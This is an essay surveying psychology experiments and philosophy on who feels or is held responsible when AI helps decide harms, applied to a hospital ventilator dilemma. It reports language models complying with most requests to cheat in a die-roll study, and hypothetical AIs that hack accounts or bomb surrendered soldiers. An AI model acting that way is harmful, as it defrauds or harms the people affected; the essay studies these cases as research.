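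Dolan (2026) wrote in a press report, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, that people consciously felt less responsible while their "unconscious brain activity" tracked their own actions more closely. But the study's participants had rated their control, not their responsibility, and nobody had measured their brain activity.

The drop in rated control may not be specific to machines. In three experiments in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. A colleague who could step in might therefore make a doctor feel less in control too. But in an earlier experiment that Le and colleagues describe, a robot lowered people's ratings and a mechanical pump didn't. It is still unclear whether a machine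 has to seem to have intentions to produce this effect.

### Pilots, motors and cadets

Other experiments have found weaker binding when people work with machines. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation in which binding decreased as automation increased. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed keys with a hidden partner to produce a tone. Binding occurred with a human partner, even when participants knew that the partner had caused the tone, but not with a computer partner, even when they knew that they had caused it themselves. *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* reports an experiment with 28 people in which the sense of agency fell sharply when the partner was a small electric motor.

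One possible explanation is that Bobby gave people an extra option, to wait for it to act, while automation often takes options away. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* cites an experiment that fits this idea, in which binding was stronger when people chose freely between four keys than when a human or a robot told them which to press. But the idea doesn't obviously explain Obhi and Hall's result, and the Bobby experiments don't show that machines generally make people feel more responsible implicitly.

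The experiments closest to a life-or-death choice used military cadets. Salatino and colleagues developed the task at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and tried it on 31 cadets, who played drone operators. Each round showed a radar grid with 1,000 allied soldiers and, two-thirds of the time, one enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies. Depending on the round, the system gave the cadets information about the risks, a recommendation, or no help.

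In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same group compared an aggressive AI, a cautious AI and no AI. In the morally difficult rounds, the AI influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none, so the drop didn't depend on the AI pushing them to attack.

The implicit measure of agency was higher in morally difficult rounds than in the others, while stated responsibility was lower with an AI than without one. The rise in implicit agency resembles the Bobby result but comes from a different comparison. A difficult choice may have made the cadets feel more involved whether or not an AI took part.

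### Advice that comes with reasons

An AI can also change what people decide without making them feel less responsible for it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how far people go along with moral advice that most would reject. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas like the trolley cases. Some participants answered alone. Others first heard answers from a group of people on a video call, from an AI, or from an AI that also gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The people on the call were actors, and the AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice.

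On the researchers' scale, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. So a short argument made the AI almost as influential as the human group, at least for hypothetical dilemmas.

Venerina and colleagues didn't measure responsibility, so their result doesn't show whether people felt less responsible. Someone who follows an AI's argument may feel that the AI made the decision, or she may find the argument convincing and think of the decision as entirely her own.

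### Six options or one

Restricting what people can choose may matter more than giving them advice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After a short video, each participant saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some people could choose from all six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the unsafe options, leaving four, two or one.

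The last emergency was impossible to solve, so the drone crashed whatever the participants did. They then rated how far they agreed that "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with only one option felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six options, which did not differ significantly from one another. The difference was large, and the number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in answers, judging by the reported test.

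The people with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. They could reject the AI's only suggestion, but they did so in just 22 of 700 decisions, and rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, and it evidently didn't make people feel very responsible.

They didn't clearly shift the responsibility to someone else, either. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility were no different from those of the other groups. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its statistical test found a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

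Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but the people with several options felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. Lorry drivers and surrogates may make the same mistake when they go over what they could have done differently.

The result is awkward for designers because the only restriction that made the drone safer was also the one that made people feel less responsible. People with one option made better decisions than everyone else in the first nine emergencies, while narrowing the choice from six options to two didn't significantly help.

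### Letting a machine do the selfish thing

Experiments with money measure how people behave. If acting badly troubles people less when a machine does part of the work, we would expect them to behave worse when they can use one.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, each participant divided $10 with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but around 35% still did, and they gave significantly less than the others.

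People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and so were people who thought it bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used it to shed some of their own responsibility. That would make sense if generous people have the most guilt to avoid. But participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the difference in giving doesn't prove that using it made anyone less generous.

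Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, assigned people to different conditions at random. Their 597 participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned a cent for each point reported, so a roll of six was worth six cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine and told it what to do in one of three ways:

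| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

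The people who set the dial could get the machine to lie without telling it to. Köbis and colleagues think this made cheating easier because people didn't have to see themselves as liars. But the people who wrote rules had to spell out each false report, and they still cheated more than people who reported their own rolls, which the researchers hadn't expected. Vague instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and handing over the reporting apparently made some difference too.

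When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other humans to. But human helpers often refused to cheat, even though they would have earned money by complying, while the language models usually obeyed. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Carrying out someone else's decision gives a last chance to refuse it, and these models rarely did. An explicit ban in the instructions made them comply less, and newer models may behave differently.

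Neither money experiment shows how guilty anyone felt. People may behave worse when they act through a machine because they feel less responsible, but they may also think nobody will blame them, or treat the experiment as a game.

### From a few cents to a death

None of these experiments involved a real death, and the participants knew it. The drone in Faas and colleagues' study carried parcels, and its crash hurt nobody. The soldiers in the cadet study were squares on a grid. In the die-roll game, someone who lied as much as possible could expect to gain only about 25 cents over ten rolls.

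The money experiments are the hardest to apply to medicine. They test whether people will use a machine to get something they want at the expense of honesty or fairness, but a clinician who moves a ventilator gains nothing from the first patient's death. She may want to avoid a painful decision, and Tontrup and Sprigman's result suggests that conscientious people could be especially tempted to involve a machine. But the students in Botti and colleagues' study showed little desire to hand over a decision about a dying baby, so people may be much less willing to delegate life-or-death decisions than decisions about money.

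A study by Botti and colleagues better supports the finding about having only one option, because the students in it were at least imagining a death. They also felt less bad when the doctors said there was no alternative.

There is also good reason to doubt that this would protect people from guilt. Williams's lorry driver had no option, and he may feel terrible even if he would say he wasn't responsible. Someone who reports little responsibility on a questionnaire minutes after a simulated crash could still lie awake after a real one. To find out, researchers would need to follow clinicians for months after decisions made with and without a machine.

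Laboratory experiments could come a little closer to real harm. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* measured temporal binding while officer cadets decided whether to obey orders to give a real person shocks on the hand. That experiment did not involve an AI, but researchers could add one.

It is plausible that working with a machine makes people feel somewhat less responsible, and that having no real alternative makes them feel much less responsible. Nobody knows how large either effect would be after a patient's death.

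### The clinician at the ventilator

In arrangement (B), a machine recommends moving the ventilator and the clinician has to confirm. She has two real options, so the drone study gives no reason to expect her to feel much less responsible. The cadets' answers suggest that the recommendation would still lower her sense of responsibility a little. These results are compatible because everyone in the drone study was overseeing an autonomous system, so the study couldn't show how the system itself affected their sense of responsibility.

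The design of the screen could change this. If the program greys out every option except moving the ventilator, or the hospital makes overruling it so slow that nobody does, she is in much the same position as the people with one option. If the program gives reasons, she may be more likely to follow it. The wording of the button she presses might also matter. A button labelled "disconnect this patient" makes her state what she is doing, as the rule-writers had to in the die-roll game, while one labelled "optimise ventilator use" is more like the dial. This effect of wording is a guess from an experiment about cheating, but a hospital could easily test it.

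The machine in (B) takes away none of her control, so she is mistaken if she feels less responsible only because it agreed with her.

Arrangement (C), in which the machine moves the ventilator unless the clinician vetoes it within ten seconds, would probably lower the feeling more, because the machine can now act without her, as Bobby could. Bobby's partners felt less in control even when they acted themselves, and the clinician in (C) might not act at all. None of the experiments put anyone in exactly her position. The closest comparison is the rounds in which Le and colleagues' participants only watched the circle stop by itself. They had no control in those rounds but rated it at 32 out of 100.

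Her veto is more useful than the one in the drone study because it would keep the first patient on the ventilator. But if ten seconds is too short to use it well, it may feel just as much like a pseudo-choice, and she would be partly right to feel less responsible.

The hospital could give her five minutes instead of ten seconds, and show her the patient's condition and the evidence behind the recommendation. She would then have a decision to make, and would probably feel more responsible for it. She might also feel worse if the patient died.

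## Do others blame a person less when a machine decided?

A clinician may feel less responsible for a patient's death if a machine helped her decide, but the patient's family may disagree. Psychologists have studied this by describing a harm to volunteers and asking whom they hold responsible. In some experiments, a machine's involvement seems to reduce the blame a person receives, in others it seems to increase it, and in others it makes no difference. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the people in the stories had done very different things.

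### Working beside an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a person more responsible when her teammate is an AI than when it is another human. Their four experiments had 1,801 participants in total. Each story described a team of two that processed loan applications at a bank. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two by moving a slider from 0 to 100.

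In the second experiment, 602 people judged a team they did not belong to. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, participants rated the human employee 0.71 standard deviations more responsible if her teammate was an AI rather than a human. When the team had only mixed up file numbers, her average responsibility rating was 54 with a human teammate and 65 with an AI. The difference among observers was smaller in the fourth experiment, where the average rose from 55 to 64.

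Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to act on its own. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they can't be sure it caused the difference. They also hadn't registered their analyses in advance.

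Participants who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. The military cadets in the previous section said they felt less responsible with an AI, but the researchers compared them with cadets who had no AI, not with cadets who had a human partner.

A slider forces people to take responsibility away from one teammate to give it to the other. If they think an AI can't be very responsible, they give the employee a higher number even if they aren't any angrier with her.

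An older study avoided this by asking about each party separately. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described a car with a main driver and a secondary driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver fails to swerve, the secondary driver fails to step in, and the car kills a pedestrian. The researchers asked 786 Americans how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and averaged the two answers:

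| Main driver and secondary driver | Rating of main driver (0 to 100) | Rating of secondary driver (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

The human's rating hardly depended on the partner, but the machine's rating fell by 11 to 15 points when its partner was human. If these ratings were converted to shares of a fixed total, the human would get 56% to 59% beside a machine and 50% beside another human, which is not far from the result in the bank experiments. So people in those experiments may have been more lenient toward the AI rather than harsher on the employee.

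If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human (87) or a machine (84). In a third experiment, with 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, which is closer to a tragic choice. People rated humans and machines about the same even when both drivers had failed to save the five, and no average rating was above 42. Awad and colleagues warn that their main finding may not apply to dilemmas, which would include taking a ventilator from one patient to save another.

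### Following advice and handing over a task

Rating blame on a slider is free, but Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people pay to punish someone. Decision-makers first chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then a representative sample of 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

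These are the average amounts they spent on punishing the selfish choice:

| Advice the decision-maker had read | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |
| No advice | 5.41 | 5.41 |

Bad advice therefore slightly reduced people's punishment, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI had given it. Leib and colleagues had predicted that human advice would reduce punishment more, and their sample was large enough to detect a difference of about one point.

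Participants held the decision-maker very slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), the average rating after someone followed selfish advice was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI. The effect is in the same direction as in the bank experiments but much smaller, perhaps because everyone knew who had made the choice.

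Leib and colleagues suggest that a two-point gap may be too small to affect what people will pay for. The responsibility question also mentioned the adviser, while the punishment question was only about the decision-maker. So people can say an adviser shares responsibility without thinking that the person who took the advice should lose any less money.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested delegation rather than advice, with 149 participants at a German university. Each person solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a stand-in's would determine a stranger's bonus. The stand-in was another participant for some people and an algorithm for others. The researchers made the algorithm exactly as error-prone as the participants. The stranger could then raise or lower that person's pay by up to €4.

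When a wrong answer cost the stranger the bonus, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 44 cents more than people who had used their own answers, a barely statistically significant difference. Those who had delegated to a human got only 10 cents more, which could easily be due to chance.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they don't report a test of whether 44 cents differs reliably from 10. The strangers also rewarded people on average even after a failure, so the result is more about thanks than punishment. The larger study by Leib and colleagues found no special leniency for people who involved an AI, but everyone in it made their own choice, so it doesn't settle whether delegating the choice protects people from blame.

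### Choosing the goal and choosing the method

A person who gives a machine a task can specify a lot or a little. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in a story about an AI that hacks into bank accounts and takes people's money. About 160 British and American participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales:

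| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | How far the user could foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 | 81 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 42 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 41 |

People blamed the user heavily for ordering the crime, although the AI carried it out. This matches the usual view of a commander who orders a killing. More surprisingly, a user who only asked for money got as much blame as one whose AI decided by itself to seek money. People gave both users about half the maximum blame, though neither had asked for anything illegal.

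In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and he did it, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. An AI that followed the same order from a human had received only 47. People apparently think a human can refuse an order and an AI can't, so they don't readily excuse a person for obeying a machine.

The description of the machine also mattered. When the story mentioned a developer who had skipped the safety tests, ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although she had done the same thing in both versions. A company could therefore make its customers look more or less guilty by changing how it describes its product.

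The slider in the bank study didn't let people assign responsibility to the bank or the company that supplied the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would have been the right answer, since nobody knew who had made the mistake. But if an AI can't be responsible, as Sparrow and Véliz argue, its half has to go to somebody else, and people might well have given some of it to the supplier.

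### A machine in the pilot's or doctor's place

Other experiments compare a person who decides with a machine that decides. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, takes its story from a film about a drone strike. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the strike might kill a child. In different versions, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

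People wanted the strike to go ahead in 80% to 83% of cases, whether the pilot or a machine was deciding. But in the first experiment, which recruited 720 people, they blamed the pilot 0.16 standard deviations less than the machines for launching the strike, and 0.28 more for cancelling it. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so he could say he was following an approved plan if he launched, but had to justify defying it if he cancelled. When the commanders gave him full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though this change could have been due to chance.

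These results leave out people who refused to treat the machine as a moral agent, who made up 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the people left out had given the machine little or no blame. Any estimate of how the public would react to a real strike has to include them.

Malle and Scheutz argued in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), a later summary of such research, that people want humans and machines to make the same choices. Newer medical experiments complicate this. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about unconscious patients, for *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025). Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor decided it than when a human doctor did, and they disapproved just as much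 when the AI only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support on or removed a respirator at the patient's request.

The patient with a 20% chance hasn't asked anyone to remove his ventilator, so a hospital should expect more disapproval if a machine decides to move it than if a doctor does. But Laakasuo and colleagues measured approval of the decision, and people can disapprove of a machine's decision without blaming the clinician on duty. They may blame the machine. The Debrief's *An Ethical Dilemma* reports a study in which people blamed an AI more than a human in the switch version of the trolley problem, but not in the footbridge version.

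### Why the results differ

The following table shows how the machine affected other people's treatment of the person:

| Study | What the person did | How others treated the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked in a team that made a mistake | More responsible than beside a human |
| Awad and colleagues | Failed to prevent a crash, as did the machine | About as much blame as beside a human |
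| Leib and colleagues | Followed selfish advice | Same punishment as after human advice |
| Feier and colleagues | Handed over a task that went wrong | Slightly better pay than for failing unaided |
| Carro and Lagnado | Told an AI to commit a crime | Much more blame than the AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | Gave an AI a harmless goal | Less blame than the AI |
| Malle and colleagues | Launched an approved strike | Less blame than a machine that launched it |

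One likely reason the results differ is that only some of the people could still intervene. The human in the shared car was supposed to watch the road, and readers of the bank story probably assumed that the employee could overrule the AI, but someone who had handed the puzzles to an algorithm could do nothing more. That would explain why people were a little kinder to the delegators, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. None of them varied only how much time the person had to step in, which would be the obvious test.

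Foreseeability probably matters too. In the hacking story, blame for the user fell along with ratings of how much she could foresee the crime. But the user who could foresee it had also ordered it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of foresight from that of intention. The size of the harm may also matter more when judging some people than others. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that blame for an AI system's users depended more on how harmful people thought the system was, while blame for its developers depended more on how unfair they thought it was.

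The answer can also depend on whether the question is about cause, blame or punishment. The AI that hacked on command scored 62 for causing the loss and 47 for blame, while its user scored 82 for cause and 87 for blame. A survey that asked only about cause would make the AI look more important than one about blame, and a survey about punishment might leave it out.

Carro and Lagnado also cite conflicting results. In two other studies of autonomous vehicles, people blamed the human less than the system, while a study of healthcare found little difference. There is probably no single rule about machines and blame that holds everywhere.

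### Blaming the nearest human

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where blame falls on the nearest human although that person had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Awad and colleagues describe the public reaction to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the software nor the driver braked for a white trailer against a bright sky. The press focused mostly on the driver and spread a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence of this. The case looks only partly like a crumple zone, because watching the road was still the driver's job.

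A person who is heavily blamed is a crumple zone only if they didn't deserve the blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies much the same tests of control and knowledge as before to civilian deaths caused by military teams of humans and machines. Many of the people judged in these experiments met both tests at least partly. The secondary driver, for example, was there only to step in when needed and failed to do so.

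The passengers of fully autonomous cars come closest to a real crumple zone. They had no part in the driving, but people still rated their blame at about 30 out of 100 when the car killed someone. Some participants may just have been reluctant to choose zero, though, since people also gave 18 to 36 points to the maker of an ordinary car, or to the car itself, when its human driver caused the death.

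The opposite error is to excuse someone who did have control. Feier and colleagues recount that Lufthansa's fares rose when Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and that Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Lufthansa chose to use the system and could have changed the prices. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry, that soldiers may take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame their equipment afterwards.

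Vague instructions make this error easier. Someone who hopes an AI will cheat for him can just tell it to make money, much as people in the die-roll experiment could turn a dial towards profit. To an observer, he looks the same as the user who only asked the AI to make money and got half the blame.

The two errors can also look alike from outside. Suppose a machine moves the ventilator from one patient to another on two different nights. Each time, the first patient dies, and the log records that a clinician was present and didn't stop the machine. The first night's clinician had ten seconds and a survival estimate she couldn't check. Her colleague on the second night had an hour, saw that the patient had begun to breathe for himself, and did nothing because he wanted to go home. A family that has read only the log will probably blame both clinicians equally, and so blame her too much and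 him too little.

A hospital can't fix this with a general rule. Always holding the clinician responsible would blame the one who barely had a choice, while always blaming the algorithm would excuse her colleague, who had more of one. The family needs to know what each clinician could see, how long each had to decide, and whether pressing the button would have kept the patient on the ventilator.

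## Is anyone responsible once the machine has decided?

In arrangement (A), a family that wants to know why their father lost his ventilator can ask the clinician who took it away. In (D), a machine moves the ventilator under a rule the hospital adopted before anyone there had met him. Some philosophers think nobody may be responsible for a death like this. Others think somebody usually is, but disagree about who.

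### The lift that learned

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. If a machine does what its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is. The manual gives the operator control over the machine by telling him what it will do.

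Matthias then imagined an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay wasn't a defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

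The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can control and predict it well enough.
2. Machines that learn sometimes do things that nobody could control or predict well enough.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

The difficulty is how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The manufacturer could know that the lift would sometimes strand somebody, even if it couldn't know that it would strand this executive. A man who keeps an aggressive dog isn't excused because he doesn't know whom it will bite. Matthias partly allows for this in a note, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

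Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells. Its programmer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because he had done the best he could. It seems right that he isn't to blame, but he decided which kind of mistake the program would tend to make, so a patient who got a false alarm can reasonably ask him to explain that decision.

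Harm that is nobody's fault isn't new. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If learning machines only add more cases like this, they create a practical problem but not a new kind of moral one.

### Soldiers who had surrendered

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers it knows have surrendered. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

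Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they couldn't predict what the machine would learn to do.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible, because his orders no longer determine what the machine attacks.
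4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The first premise is about respect for enemy soldiers. Sparrow thinks an army treats them like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. He thinks their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He makes the same complaint about anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides which passer-by will die.

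The steps about the programmers and the commander also assume that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. That claim is too strong. If an officer puts a soldier he knows to be murderous in charge of prisoners, the officer is responsible for that decision even though the soldier kills them freely. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about machines, that a commander may have no control over a particular harm but still control the risk of it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

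Sparrow could answer that the officer is responsible only because he knew about the soldier. If years of testing gave no hint that the aircraft would attack prisoners, the commander took no unreasonable risk. But Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for them. He objects to weapons that typically cause such accidents. If a weapon typically causes massacres, commanders will soon know it and will be responsible for continuing to use it.

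He also accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles get faster.

The machine in (D) is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft because it doesn't choose its own aims. It moves ventilators on the hospital's instructions. Its survival estimates may come from a model that nobody can fully predict, so Matthias's argument is more relevant here.

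### What exactly is missing?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps. With Da Silva's short definitions, they can be applied to the ventilator:

- *Culpability gap*: nobody deserves blame for the patient's death.
- *Moral accountability gap*: people become less able to reflect on what they do and to explain what others do. A clinician who has relied on the program for years may be unable to say why her own ward treats patients as it does.
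- *Public accountability gap*: people can't get reasons for a decision. The hospital can't tell the family why the program gave their father a 20% chance.
- *Active responsibility gap*: people don't understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does, so they may not take on the job of preventing harm. The engineers think the hospital is watching for errors, and the hospital thinks the engineers are.

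Da Silva worries that using one name for these causes confusion, because they need different remedies. The active responsibility gap is the easiest to close, since the hospital and the engineers could do so by agreeing on who checks what.

### Looking behind the machine

The most common answer to Matthias is tracing, which means following the harm back to the people who designed, approved or deployed the machine. In (D) that would include the engineers, the managers who bought the program and the committee that wrote the rule. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

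Tracing identifies people who contributed to a death, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. A program with a better record than his classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with the program before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies.

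This death can easily be traced to the radiologist, since he would have caught the cancer without the program, but it is much harder to say what he should have done differently, given what he knew. If he had deferred to a more experienced colleague instead, he would be just as innocent, but the colleague could explain her mistake and might be to blame for it. The program can't explain its mistake or be to blame for it, and tracing the death to the radiologist doesn't fill that gap in responsibility.

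Danaher describes a more specific model from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. People can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even without controlling every movement, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who supervise and direct machines. Others have made a similar comparison with trained animals.

This model of responsibility works well for (B), where the clinician supervises the program and nothing happens without her. In (D) nobody supervises the machine on the night, so the responsible person would have to be whoever set it going and could still withdraw it. A supervisor also needs some understanding of what they are supervising. A surgeon can ask a trainee why he wants to cut in a particular place. If the hospital can't find out why its program rates some patients so low, it is a poor supervisor, though it may be to blame for putting itself in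 that position.

Daniel Tigard, who defends limited ways of holding machines responsible, denies that there is a responsibility gap. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if the harm can be traced to a person, that person is responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, he thinks it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible.

But someone who believes in the gap already accepts that nobody is a fitting target. They object that somebody would have been if a person had done the same thing. According to Da Silva, Himmelreich defines a gap as a case where something with at least a minimal form of agency does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did it would have been. A landslide doesn't leave a gap because it isn't an agent, but a hospital that replaces a clinician with a machine might. Its choice has deprived the family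 of a person who would have had to explain herself, and they aren't mistaken to mind that.

Oimann and Tollon think the two sides are repeating an older dispute about whether being responsible depends on people's practices of holding each other responsible. Tigard believes it does. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who shared this belief and also accepted that there is a responsibility gap, perhaps because people can change a practice to fit a new machine. But a practice can be wrong. Toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if people started blaming them for everything they broke.

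### Does a person who delegates lose any responsibility?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for what follows. In Danaher's version of one of Di Nucci's examples, a hospital's managers have to divide money between treatments for different illnesses. They let a machine do it, and something goes wrong. If they had divided the money themselves, they would clearly be responsible. Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change this, because they still chose how to settle the question. The manufacturer may share the responsibility if the software was faulty, but that doesn't reduce the managers' responsibility.

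Lang and colleagues illustrate the same view with a weighted lottery for scarce treatment. On Di Nucci's account, clinicians who run the lottery on a computer are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a board. This is hard to dispute for the lottery, because the clinicians have already decided how to choose and the computer only carries out the draw. The radiologist's case is less clear, since he relied on the program for information he didn't have.

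Danaher accepts that the managers are responsible for deciding to delegate. He gives three reasons for denying that they are as responsible for the result as before:

- *Distance.* Delegating can be the right thing to do even if the result is bad. Two farmers who can't agree about a shared field may be wise to ask an arbitrator to divide it. Their decision is "sealed off" from hers, which is the point of having an arbitrator.
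- *Restraint.* People who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame someone for delegating one.
- *No responsibility to lose.* If it is unfair to hold people responsible for the outcomes of tragic choices, as Danaher thinks it often is, the managers arguably shouldn't have been responsible even if they had decided by themselves.

The farmers are a good example of delegation that reduces responsibility, but their arbitrator is a person. If she divides the field unfairly, she is responsible, and they can ask her to explain. The example doesn't show what happens when no person makes the decision.

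Restraint is good advice about how to treat the managers, but it doesn't show that they are less responsible. And if nobody was responsible for a tragic choice to begin with, delegating it removes no responsibility, as Di Nucci said. The third reply is also more plausible about blame than about answerability. A physician who could save only one of two patients may deserve no blame, but she still owes the other patient's family an explanation.

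Di Nucci seems right that the managers remain answerable, but his claim is harder to accept when applied to blame. If the software makes an arithmetic error that no reasonable test would have revealed, the managers aren't to blame for it, though they might have been if they had carelessly made the same error themselves.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that a person can be responsible for a harm without having done anything wrong. On his account of strict answerability, two conditions are enough:

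1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

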